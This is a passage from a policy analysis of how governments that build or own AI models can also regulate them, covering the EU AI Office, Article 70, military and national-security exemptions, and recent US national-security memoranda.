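The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. To pay out 5% of $7 trillion, the fund would need $350 billion a year. Because the other half of the shares would receive the same dividends, the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion a year. The commission would therefore be under heavy pressure to make the companies profitable quickly.

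Voters would feel some of this pressure too. If a safety rule reduced the value of the fund by 10%, the annual payment would eventually fall by about $100 per person. By contrast, if the government received 5% of OpenAI and paid out 5% of the stake's value every year, each American would get about $6. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose money.

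Wilkins and Tucker, who favour public shareholdings, argue that the central question is whether the public will have a say in how a few companies remake work and public discourse. They criticise the Trump administration for acquiring stakes with little or no public debate. They also point out that public shareholdings are common in other rich countries, citing Volkswagen as an example. Volkswagen is an awkward precedent, because American regulators exposed its cheating on emissions tests in 2015. However, the German state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the company's votes, was not responsible for regulating car emissions.

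Other supporters say that taxpayers funded much of the research behind AI and should share in the returns. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that tracks the federal deals, told Harder that government money can support long-term projects that private investors consider too risky. His argument is stronger for mines and chip factories than for the leading AI companies, which have attracted enormous private investment.

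Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money, and a regulator could help it by not enforcing a costly rule.

Some free-market critics also fear that the government would entrench the largest companies. If it took an equal share of each, as OpenAI reportedly suggested, that would reduce its incentive to favour one over another. It would still have a reason to favour all of them over start-ups in which it owned no shares.

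As of early December 2026, the government and OpenAI do not appear to have announced an agreement. The administration has continued its wider investment programme and, according to Harder's November article, has committed more than $30 billion in nearly 50 deals, mostly involving semiconductors, critical minerals and energy. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and he will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

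Democrats will control that Congress but disagree about state shareholdings. Jennifer Granholm, who was energy secretary under President Biden, is open to "a little bit of an ownership slice" for national security or competitiveness, while Casten considers buying stakes in public companies very dangerous. Claims Journal reports that Democrats also plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. If Congress sets these rules before the government acquires shares, lawmakers will not have to vote on measures that could reduce the value of the public's own holdings.

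### Indonesia's Danantara and Britain's Sovereign AI Unit

Indonesia launched Danantara in February 2025 to hold the state's shares in its companies and to make new investments. It answers to the president, and its first chief executive, Rosan Roeslani, was also the investment minister. Its companies include Telkom, which runs data centres, and PLN, which supplies most of the country's electricity. A strict rule on AI data centres could therefore cost Danantara money in more than one business, and its chief executive would sit in the cabinet that discussed the rule.

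The £500 million behind Britain's Sovereign AI Unit would buy less than 0.1% of OpenAI at its 2026 valuation. A fund this small can support young companies, but the treasury would lose little money if a safety rule hurt them. If those companies are well behind the frontier, strict rules for frontier models might even help them by holding back their largest competitors.

The British conflict has more to do with how the government is organised. In 2025, the government set up the unit within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy and houses the AI Security Institute. One minister could therefore be responsible for promoting British AI companies, proposing the rules they must follow and overseeing the institute that tests the most advanced models.

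## What makes an AI regulator independent of the state's own projects

A regulator's independence from a state AI project depends on who can put pressure on the regulator, and how. Separate offices and a separate name don't guarantee independence, because the regulator may still do as a minister wishes, while a regulator in the same ministry as the project may still be free to rule against it. Anyone can check most of the following features in a law or a budget.

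| Check | Stronger independence | Weaker independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | Parliament, or several bodies together, for a fixed term | One minister, at any time |
| Who sets the budget? | Parliament votes a separate sum | The parent ministry decides what to pass on |
| Who may give instructions? | Nobody, on individual cases | The minister or senior officials |
| Who answers for the state's model? | A different minister | The same minister |
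| Does the regulator publish its decisions? | Yes, including decisions to drop a case | Only penalties, or nothing |
| Who can appeal? | The developer and people the model affects | Only the developer |

The last two checks matter more for a state's model than for a private one. A regulator that wants to protect a model can do nothing, and the developer won't appeal lenient treatment. Outsiders can challenge the leniency only if they know about it and a court will hear them.

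In 2002 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi turned checks of this kind into an index that rates an agency's legal rules from 0 to 1, covering matters such as the head's term of office, relations with government and parliament, finances and powers. But a high average can hide a weakness that defeats independence. A regulator with full marks on five of the six checks above and zero on the instructions check would average 0.83, yet a minister could still order it to leave a model alone.

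The political scientist Martino Maggetti compared regulatory agencies in several Western European countries in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies and those that belonged to a European network of regulators tended to be more independent of politicians. Most AI regulators are only a few years old, so even those with strong legal protection may find it hard to resist pressure from a minister.

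### The EU's AI Office

The European Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed a more independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, accountable to the Parliament and the Council, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. In January 2024 the Commission instead created the office inside DG CNECT, its department for digital policy.

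The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the office subject to DG CNECT's annual management plan and requires it to promote AI as well as enforce the AI Act. The office must support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that makes the EU more competitive, and it must cooperate with EuroHPC, the body behind Europe's shared supercomputers. This is another conflict of obligation, because a strict ruling against a European model could serve the office's duty to enforce the Act but undermine its duty to promote AI.

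The EU AI Office draws its officials from DG CNECT's existing staff. Its operating money comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme. The programme also pays for about €20.6 million of OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million budget, according to AIwire (2025). If that grant comes from the AI part too, enforcing the rules and building European models compete for the same money.

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that DG CNECT's plan directly influences the AI Office's priorities and resources. DG CNECT works under Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, whose job includes reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French minister could not lawfully order the office to spare Mistral. However, the treaties do not protect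 the office's staff from the commissioner above them.

OpenEuroLLM is a fairly mild test of this arrangement, because the EU owns no part of it and the AI Act frees most open models from some documentation duties. EUROPA's model will be a harder test, because it will probably be large enough for the Act to presume a systemic risk. Engineers often estimate the arithmetic needed to train a language model as:

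C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. Developers of leading models use considerably more. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the number of operations. If EUROPA's model activated only a tenth of its parameters, it would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

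If the model crosses the threshold, the AI Office will have to judge whether EUROPA has done enough to reduce the model's dangers. The office is part of the Commission, which chose EUROPA for the project, so a finding that the model was unsafe would embarrass the office's own institution.

### What the AI Office must publish and who can challenge it

The July 2026 amendments gave the office stronger powers over some AI systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying model. The changed text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office can inspect a provider's premises, demand access to its systems and fine it. It must publish its decision when it finds a breach, accepts a binding promise to fix a problem or closes a case without finding a breach. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase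 the fines.

These are good rules for cases that the office opens, but if it never opens a case, it has no such decision to publish. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised a related concern while the amendments were still a draft. In their full opinion, they warned that national authorities might be unable to act if the AI Office did not want to, because its power over these systems is exclusive (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

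The final law partly deals with this. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to investigate, and the office must reply within four months. If it refuses, it must give reasons, but only to the authority that asked. The public might therefore not learn why the office declined to investigate a system.

Outsiders can also complain directly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the channels:

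- People and organisations can complain about AI systems that the office supervises, but not about whether a general-purpose model follows the rules for such models.
- Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about its provider.
- People with a professional connection to a provider can report it anonymously.

All three channels for complaining that a general-purpose model broke the rules lead to the AI Office, so a complaint about a model that the EU had paid for would go to the department that promotes European AI. An engineer on the OpenEuroLLM project could use the anonymous channel to complain about its model, but a member of the public with no connection to the project could not use any of the three. Companies that complain must give their names, and the provider may later see the file, which could discourage a small firm that depends on the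 model.

The office has had little time to show how it handles such cases, because its new powers over AI systems and its power to fine model providers date only from August 2026.

### Article 70 and its limits

The AI Act's main independence rule is in Article 70. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, these authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must give them enough money and expert staff, and report to the Commission on these resources every two years.

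Article 70 is a weak guarantee of independence by the standards of the six checks. It does not specify who may appoint or dismiss the head of an authority, and it does not expressly forbid ministers from giving instructions. It also lets governments organise the work as they see fit, as long as the authorities remain impartial. A ministry that funds a national model could therefore argue that a separate team in the same building satisfies the rule.

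The Act sets a stricter rule for high-risk systems in policing, migration, courts and elections. Their supervisor must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions. Under EU data protection law, those conditions include freedom from outside instructions, a separate public budget and protection against arbitrary dismissal. The stricter rule does not cover systems that decide who gets welfare benefits, although the Act also treats these as high-risk. A benefits ministry that built its own AI could therefore face a less independent supervisor than a police force that did the same.

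The AI Office is not a national authority, so Article 70 does not apply to it directly. The Act's definition of "national competent authority", quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024), extends to the Data Protection Supervisor but not to the AI Office.

A lawyer could still argue that the duty of independence extends to the office. The introductory text of the July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the office the "same role and responsibility" as a market surveillance authority when it supervises AI systems, and Article 70 requires those authorities to be independent. But introductory text only helps courts interpret a law, and the binding article gives the office the powers of such an authority without mentioning Article 70. The argument also would not apply to general-purpose models,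 which the Commission supervises under a different part of the Act.

The AI Office has some duty to be impartial. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to treat people's affairs impartially and fairly, and the amendments confirm that the office must follow the Charter. A company facing a fine could cite this duty to argue that the office had treated a state-backed rival more leniently. But the Charter does not give the office a separate budget or protect its head from the Commission.

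### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The Supervisor does much better on the six checks. The Parliament and the Council jointly choose the Supervisor for a five-year term from a list drawn up by the Commission. Only the Court of Justice can order a dismissal, so the Commission cannot remove the official who supervises its use of AI. The office has its own section of the EU budget, and the law forbids the Supervisor to take instructions.

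The Supervisor's power over the Commission's own AI is less certain. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office has exclusive power over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Read literally, this could include eSummary, the summarising service that runs on the translation department's model. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 74* makes the Supervisor the market surveillance authority for EU institutions.

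The EDPB and EDPS asked legislators to write an exclusion for EU institutions' systems into Article 75 itself, partly to keep supervision independent. Legislators put it only in the introductory text, but that text is clear enough that a court would probably side with the EDPS in a dispute about eSummary.

It is less clear who enforces the rules on the underlying model. Under the definitions in Article 3, the Commission enforces them on its own model. The introductory text supports that reading because it gives the Commission "exclusive competence" over general-purpose models, with no exception for its own. But Article 70 makes the Supervisor the competent authority wherever EU institutions fall within the Act, and that wording could include an institution that develops a model.

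Legal independence is also of limited use without enough staff. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor at the time, told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 that his office had set up a separate AI unit by moving staff from other teams and hiring new people (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). He also described a trial "sandbox", in which institutions can test AI under supervision. The trial was partly meant to show whether his office had the skills and people to run a full version.

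Wiewiórowski described his early work as a "soft approach to enforcement". Before the bans on the most dangerous uses of AI took effect in February 2025, his office wrote to the EU institutions, asking them to look for banned practices, stop any they found and report back. None reported any. There may have been none, but the institutions were judging themselves, and one that misunderstood the bans would also have reported nothing.

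A voluntary survey by the Supervisor's office found that the institutions' potentially high-risk uses of AI were concentrated in employment and in security, migration and justice. The office has since visited Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency, to prepare for supervising them. Close contact can help a small regulator understand complicated systems, but it can also make the staff more sympathetic to the agencies. The main test of the office's independence will therefore come when the rules for most high-risk uses start to apply.

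The Supervisor also has a conflict of interest. The AI Act requires the office to assess certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, before EU institutions use them, and to police them afterwards. If it approved a system that later proved unsafe, it would have to investigate its own mistake. The office must also follow the Act when it uses AI itself, and on the wording of Article 70 it supervises its own compliance.

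### South Korea, Spain and Saudi Arabia

In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT both sponsors national models and administers the country's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The ministry can investigate companies under the law and order them to correct violations. In August 2025, it chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to compete to build national foundation models (large models that many products can be built on). The ministry supports the teams with computing power and data, and drops the weaker ones in stages.

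The competition gives the ministry detailed knowledge of the models it may later have to regulate, but also a reason to protect the winner, because a serious fault would cast doubt on the ministry's own choice. When the law took effect, the ministry planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines. The delay gives every developer time to adjust, but it also means it will take longer to see how strictly the ministry treats the teams it has backed.

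Spain created a separate regulator, AESIA, in 2023 to supervise AI. However, AESIA's statute attaches it to the ministry for digital policy and makes the state secretary for digitalisation and AI its president. The same state secretary's department promotes ALIA, a family of models for Spanish and the country's other official languages, built under the leadership of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Unlike the EU's AI Office, AESIA has its own legal personality, but it does no better than the Office on the fourth check.

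Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to be impartial, which gives critics of the Spanish arrangement a legal argument that critics of the AI Office do not have. A court could ask whether an agency can be impartial about a model that its president's department promotes. The answer might depend on whether the president takes part in individual cases or leaves them to the agency's director and staff.

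Saudi Arabia has combined the roles of AI developer and regulator most closely. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic language models. It also leads national AI policy, publishes ethical principles for AI and enforces the country's data protection law. HUMAIN, a state-owned company, took over ALLaM's commercial development in 2025, so SDAIA is no longer the main seller of its own model.

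After that transfer, SDAIA and HUMAIN still answer to the same person. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN, and SDAIA reports to him as prime minister. To bring a data protection case against ALLaM, SDAIA would therefore have to act against a company its own superior chairs. As of 2025, Saudi Arabia also had no general AI law comparable to the EU's, so SDAIA had few binding rules on AI safety to enforce.

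### The case for combining the roles

The best argument for combining the roles of developer and regulator is that few people understand advanced AI well enough to regulate it. Novelli and colleagues note that public bodies have to compete for experts with some of the best-funded companies in the world. A small country might have only a few dozen suitable people, and dividing them between a ministry and an independent regulator could leave both too weak. People who have trained a large model may also be better at finding faults in someone else's.

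Combining roles can also save time. EU legislators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission founded the AI Office less than seven weeks later, before the Act became law. A fully independent agency would have needed its own legislation. Novelli and colleagues similarly point out that a new national regulator can specialise in AI but usually takes a long time to set up, while an existing one already has staff and knowledge of its industry.

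Finally, a single office can make policy more consistent. Novelli and colleagues imagine a healthcare AI that uses sensitive personal data. The AI Office might emphasise its benefits for patients while the data protection board insists on strict privacy rules, and their disagreement could delay a useful product. A critic of combined roles, though, would value this disagreement because it makes public a risk that a single office might have settled privately in favour of its own project.

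A shortage of experts is a better reason for a regulator and a state developer to share staff than to share a minister. The amended AI Act already allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors and, if national authorities agree, to borrow theirs. A regulator could use engineers from a national laboratory to test a private company's model, and outside experts to test the laboratory's own. Using outsiders would be slower and more expensive, but only for the few models in which the state has a stake.

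The argument about speed also weakens once a regulator exists. The Commission's founding decision allowed for changes to the AI Office after the Act became law. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but kept the office inside the Commission and gave it more power. They no longer needed to set up an enforcer quickly, so they needed another reason to keep the roles together.

Novelli and colleagues prefer a compromise in which a Commission department makes policy and one or more agencies work at arm's length from it. They cite research showing that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department. Moving the AI Office out of DG CNECT would therefore help most if the new agency also had its own budget and a head the Commission could not remove.

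## Exemptions for military and national security AI

Even an independent regulator can act only on AI that the law covers, and many AI laws exempt military and national security uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that such exemptions recur across its sample. They matter most when the state has built the model itself, because the government may then decide whether its own model qualifies.

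### The wording of the EU exemption

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity" involved.

The exemption in the Commission's 2021 proposal was narrower, covering only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether this would cover activities such as peacekeeping or helping other countries to fight terrorism. The final text probably covers them, because legislators added defence and national security to the exempt purposes. They also dropped the word "developed".

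The main limit on the exemption is the word "exclusively." According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a system sold for both national security and another purpose must comply with the Act. The Commission's example is a company that offers live facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security. The Act always covers police work, even when it deals with threats to public security, and it also covers the activities of Europol and Frontex.

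The phrase "with or without modification" avoids arguments about how much a civilian product must change before it becomes a military one. An army that uses a translation program unaltered gets the same exemption as one that rebuilds it for the battlefield. The exemption covers only the army's use, so the program's civilian customers keep their protection.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" makes the exemption depend on the purpose of the work, not who does it. A private contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service is exempt. A defence ministry that used AI to sort civilian pension claims would struggle to show an exclusively military purpose.

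The legal basis for the exemption is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". *Recital 24*, in the Act's introductory text, gives a second reason for exempting military and defence systems, which is that they are already subject to public international law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one but left the exemption unchanged.

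### Shared, transferred and leaked systems

Suppose a government trains a general-purpose model that its army and its tax office both want to use. If it gives them the same document assistant, the assistant has both a civilian and a military purpose, so the government must make it comply with the Act. The army can still use it for operations, and the Act does not regulate that use. The government could instead build two assistants on the same model. The army's assistant would be exempt, and only the tax office's would have to comply. A state that builds its own software can therefore influence how much of it the Act covers by deciding how to divide it into systems.

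If an intelligence service takes over a civilian system for summarising public records and retrains it to pick out suspects, the new use is exempt under Recital 24. The original provider keeps its duties towards civilian users, but the Act does not require anyone to test the system again for its new purpose, even though errors could now do more harm, such as putting an innocent person under surveillance.

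The EU AI Act's military exemption ends as soon as someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily. Under the Commission's guidelines, the new user must first check that the system complies with the Act. A police force that borrowed an army's drone-image software to watch a demonstration might struggle to prove compliance, because the army never had to write the documentation that the Act requires and may have classified whatever it did write.

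A stolen model would be harder to deal with. If someone published a defence ministry's model files and a company built a product with them, the company would have to comply with the Act. The ministry probably would not, because the Act defines a provider as a body that puts a system or model on the market, or puts a system into service, under its own name.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), points out that a company selling to both police and intelligence agencies would need two versions of its system to benefit from the Act's national security exemption, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That may be unprofitable, so Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exemption will matter more as a political statement than in practice. This prediction is reasonable for private suppliers, but a state that builds its own model does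 not need a civilian market to pay for it.

### Whether the exemption covers the underlying model

The central sentence of Article 2(3) exempts AI *systems* but does not mention general-purpose *models*. If a company sells such a model to the public and an army builds a targeting tool on it, the tool is exempt, but the company must still follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

A model that a company builds solely for a defence ministry is a harder case. Read literally, the central sentence does not free it, so the company would owe the AI Office the same documents as any other provider. The ministry would have two good replies:

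- The opening words of Article 2(3) protect national powers over national security "in any event", and nothing limits those words to systems.
- Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this question. Even if it decided that the model rules applied, the second reply could prevent the AI Office from seeing the evidence it needed to enforce them.

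If the ministry trained the model itself and never released it, the model rules might not apply, because they depend on a provider placing the model on the market. Recital 97, another part of the introductory text, partly closes this gap by treating a model as on the market when its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. A tax office's in-house model would often not qualify for that exception, since tax decisions affect people's rights. A defence ministry could argue that its own system is exempt under Article 2(3), so putting it into service does not bring the model under the Act.

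The Act's general exemption for research and development extends to models, because its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), excludes prototypes and research models that have not yet reached the market. Defence ministries therefore lost little when legislators removed "developed" from the military exemption. For the same reason, the Act would do little about a dangerous model that escaped from a government laboratory during training.

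### The Court of Justice on national security claims

Governments had a reason to define the exemption so broadly. On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice ruled on several national laws about communications data. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make phone and internet companies send customers' communications records to the intelligence agencies in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such records. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the measures protected national security.

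The Court disagreed. It accepted that each country defines its own essential security interests, but held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Under the ruling, EU law covered orders that made companies store data or hand it over, but not what a state's agencies did entirely by themselves.

The Court still allowed governments to require companies to store everyone's data when the country faced a serious threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable, as long as the order was limited in time and a court or independent body could review it. The AI Act's exemption has no time limit and requires no such review.

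The ruling in *La Quadrature du Net* also defined national security as protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", for example against terrorism. A general risk of crime or unrest, even a serious one, is a matter of public security instead. In later cases, the Court held that national security does not include road safety or the organisation of the courts. A government therefore could not exempt a model by calling it a security system if the model issued traffic fines or assigned cases to judges.

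Other cases would be less clear. Vogiatzoglou reads the Court as treating severe threats that are present or foreseeable as matters of national security, and general, permanent threats as matters of public security. A developer cannot apply that test when it releases a system, because it does not know which threats the system will be used against.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" removes the Court's distinction between public and private bodies. Member states had sought a similar exemption in 2021, in a proposed privacy regulation that never became law. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's version conflicts with the Court's case law, which takes priority over the Act. This is possible, but the 2020 cases interpreted an existing privacy law, and legislators can usually choose what a new law covers. The Court may be more likely to read "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly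 than to strike down the exemption.

For now, the rulings have more effect through data protection law, which applies alongside the AI Act. If an intelligence service trained a model on records that a phone company had been forced to hand over, EU privacy law would still apply to the company's handover. That could protect the people in the records, but it would not replace the AI Act's rules on testing and documentation.

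### Arguments for and against the exemption

The best legal argument for the exemption is that member states never gave the EU responsibility for national security. An EU law that set conditions for intelligence software would be open to challenge, and governments might ignore it. But this argument gives national parliaments no reason to exempt these systems from their own laws.

Secrecy is another reason for these exemptions, since an enemy who knew which images confused a missile-warning system could exploit the weakness. But a government can restrict who sees test results and still require the tests. EU legislators took a similar approach to policing and migration systems when they created the non-public section of the EU database. Supervisors with security clearances could likewise check intelligence systems, although allies who share secrets might object to more people seeing them.

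Defenders of these exemptions also argue that separate law already governs military AI. This is convincing for weapons, because product safety rules are a poor fit for products designed to harm people. It is less convincing for an intelligence service that uses AI to decide which of its country's citizens to watch, because the laws of war do not govern ordinary domestic surveillance.

The main argument against the exemption is that governments decide which of their own systems qualify. The AI Act does not require a ministry to register an exempt system or tell a regulator that it is relying on the exemption. The Commission and national authorities must ensure that governments apply the exemption strictly, but they may never learn that a system exists. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the exemption to areas such as border management. Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over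 Pegasus, a phone spyware program, as a precedent for governments using national security claims to avoid EU oversight.

Self-labelling is especially tempting for a government with a national model. If tests showed that the model was unreliable, moving it to a security agency would exempt its use there from the Act and could keep the results secret. But the government would have to give up the system's civilian uses, so a ministry that wanted a public chatbot would gain nothing.

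Critics also object that no comparable rules replace the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* leaves defence and national security out of its survey, partly because governments often do not publish their rules for them. When they do not, outsiders cannot tell whether any rules exist. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and security are very basic and already include many exceptions for the police, which makes it harder to argue that security agencies could not meet them.

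### The Council of Europe and South Korea

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The exemptions in this treaty and in South Korea's AI Basic Act cover development more directly than the EU's do.

| Law | What it exempts | Is development exempt? |
|---|---|---|
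| EU AI Act | Systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Not under this clause, but other clauses exempt most development before release |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence; also national security activities, if a country chooses | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree | Yes |

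The convention's national security exemption covers activities within the "lifecycle" of an AI system. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) defines this as everything from design to retirement, including building and fine-tuning models. A government can therefore keep a security model outside the convention from the design stage. It must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.

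That condition has some force because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security. A person harmed by an exempt AI system could still bring a human rights case if they could find out about the system. For this reason, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from CINGO, the Council's conference of non-governmental organisations, starts from the Human Rights Convention, which it calls the centrepiece of the Council's human rights system. Vogiatzoglou likewise considers the AI treaty's wider exemption hard to justify.

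The treaty will not fill the gap in the AI Act. An EU decision published by EU Monitor confirms that the treaty does not cover national security activities, and that the EU will implement it through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

The Korean exemption requires AI to be both developed *and* used solely for defence or national security. If the Korean army adopted one of the national foundation models that the science ministry is sponsoring, the law would, on a literal reading, still apply to the model because its developers did not build it only for defence. The EU's wording would exempt the army's use. China exempts services that are not offered to the public, whatever their purpose.

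The South Korean government can define the exemption for military and national security AI by presidential decree, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government that sponsors national models can therefore help decide which of them the law covers.

APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights groups, list the exemption among the main controversies of Korea's law. They also criticise the law for its weak penalties and for not banning any AI systems. An exempt system in Korea therefore escapes fewer obligations than one in the EU, and the rest of the law may be a bigger problem than the exemption.

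### International law on military AI

International humanitarian law applies in armed conflict whether or not a weapon uses AI. Armed forces must distinguish between fighters and civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders still have these duties when they follow a model's recommendation.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The duty applies when a state studies or develops a weapon as well as when it buys one, so it begins earlier than most of the AI Act's duties. All EU members have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon conducts its own legal reviews of weapons.

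Weapons reviews have two weaknesses as a substitute for AI regulation. The state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results, so the conflict of interest remains. Reviews also do not cover everything an army or intelligence service might do with a general-purpose model. A model that selects targets probably needs a review, while a model that translates documents probably does not. It is less clear whether a model that summarises intelligence for a commander needs one, even though a mistake in the summary could lead to a strike on the wrong building.

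No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want them regulated or banned.

### The American framework and its replacement

In October 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which set public rules for AI in national security. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes it as nearly 40 pages long and more comprehensive than anything the government had previously published on the subject.

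A separate framework turned the memorandum into rules for agencies. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, an article by an American privacy group, it did three things:

- It banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights.
- It identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny.
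- It set minimum practices for managing risks, including testing and human oversight.

The framework applied to AI that agencies built or bought, but its bans and safeguards covered only particular uses. Agencies enforced the rules on themselves and could waive some of them. Even so, a journalist or member of Congress could compare an agency's conduct with a published list.

The framework is no longer in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to adopt AI faster. It allows them to develop their own models when commercial ones do not suit their security needs or missions.

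NSPM-11 contains some safeguards. Agencies must make sure their AI is reliable and controllable, and they may not use it to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations. But the memorandum has no equivalent of the old lists of high-impact uses and minimum practices. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

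EPIC argues that most of NSPM-11 works against its stated aim of protecting civil liberties, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious approach. These assessments partly concern different things. The new security requirements for AI are stricter than Trump's earlier policy, which had given AI companies a relatively free hand, but replacing specific published limits with general principles loosens protections for people whom the government's own AI might watch or misidentify.

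The memorandum also weakens private suppliers' ability to act as a check on the government. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant temporary exceptions. The government has a good reason to stop a supplier from switching off a system during a war, but the same rule will make it harder for companies to insist on limits the government does not want, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

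The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director had 90 days, until early September, to write a more detailed policy for AI in national security systems, keeping it as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the committee's members include the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, both acting through their chief information officers. The agencies that run the systems therefore help to write the rules for them. The committee and the budget director do not appear to have published the policy, if they have finished it. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether it adds or removes restrictions.

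The Pentagon had the same 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive includes oversight processes for such weapons but no specific testing protocols for AI. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions in the update, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

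As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. Even when it does, a future president could replace the new rules as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. Rules in a statute, such as those proposed in S. 2938, a Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI models, would be harder to undo.

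## Rules for ordinary public-sector AI, lighter and stricter

Most government AI does civilian work, such as checking benefit claims, choosing tax returns to audit or matching faces at a border. The EU AI Act applies to these uses because its military and security exemption does not cover them. Public bodies can get easier treatment than companies on fines and secrecy, but they also have some duties that most companies do not.

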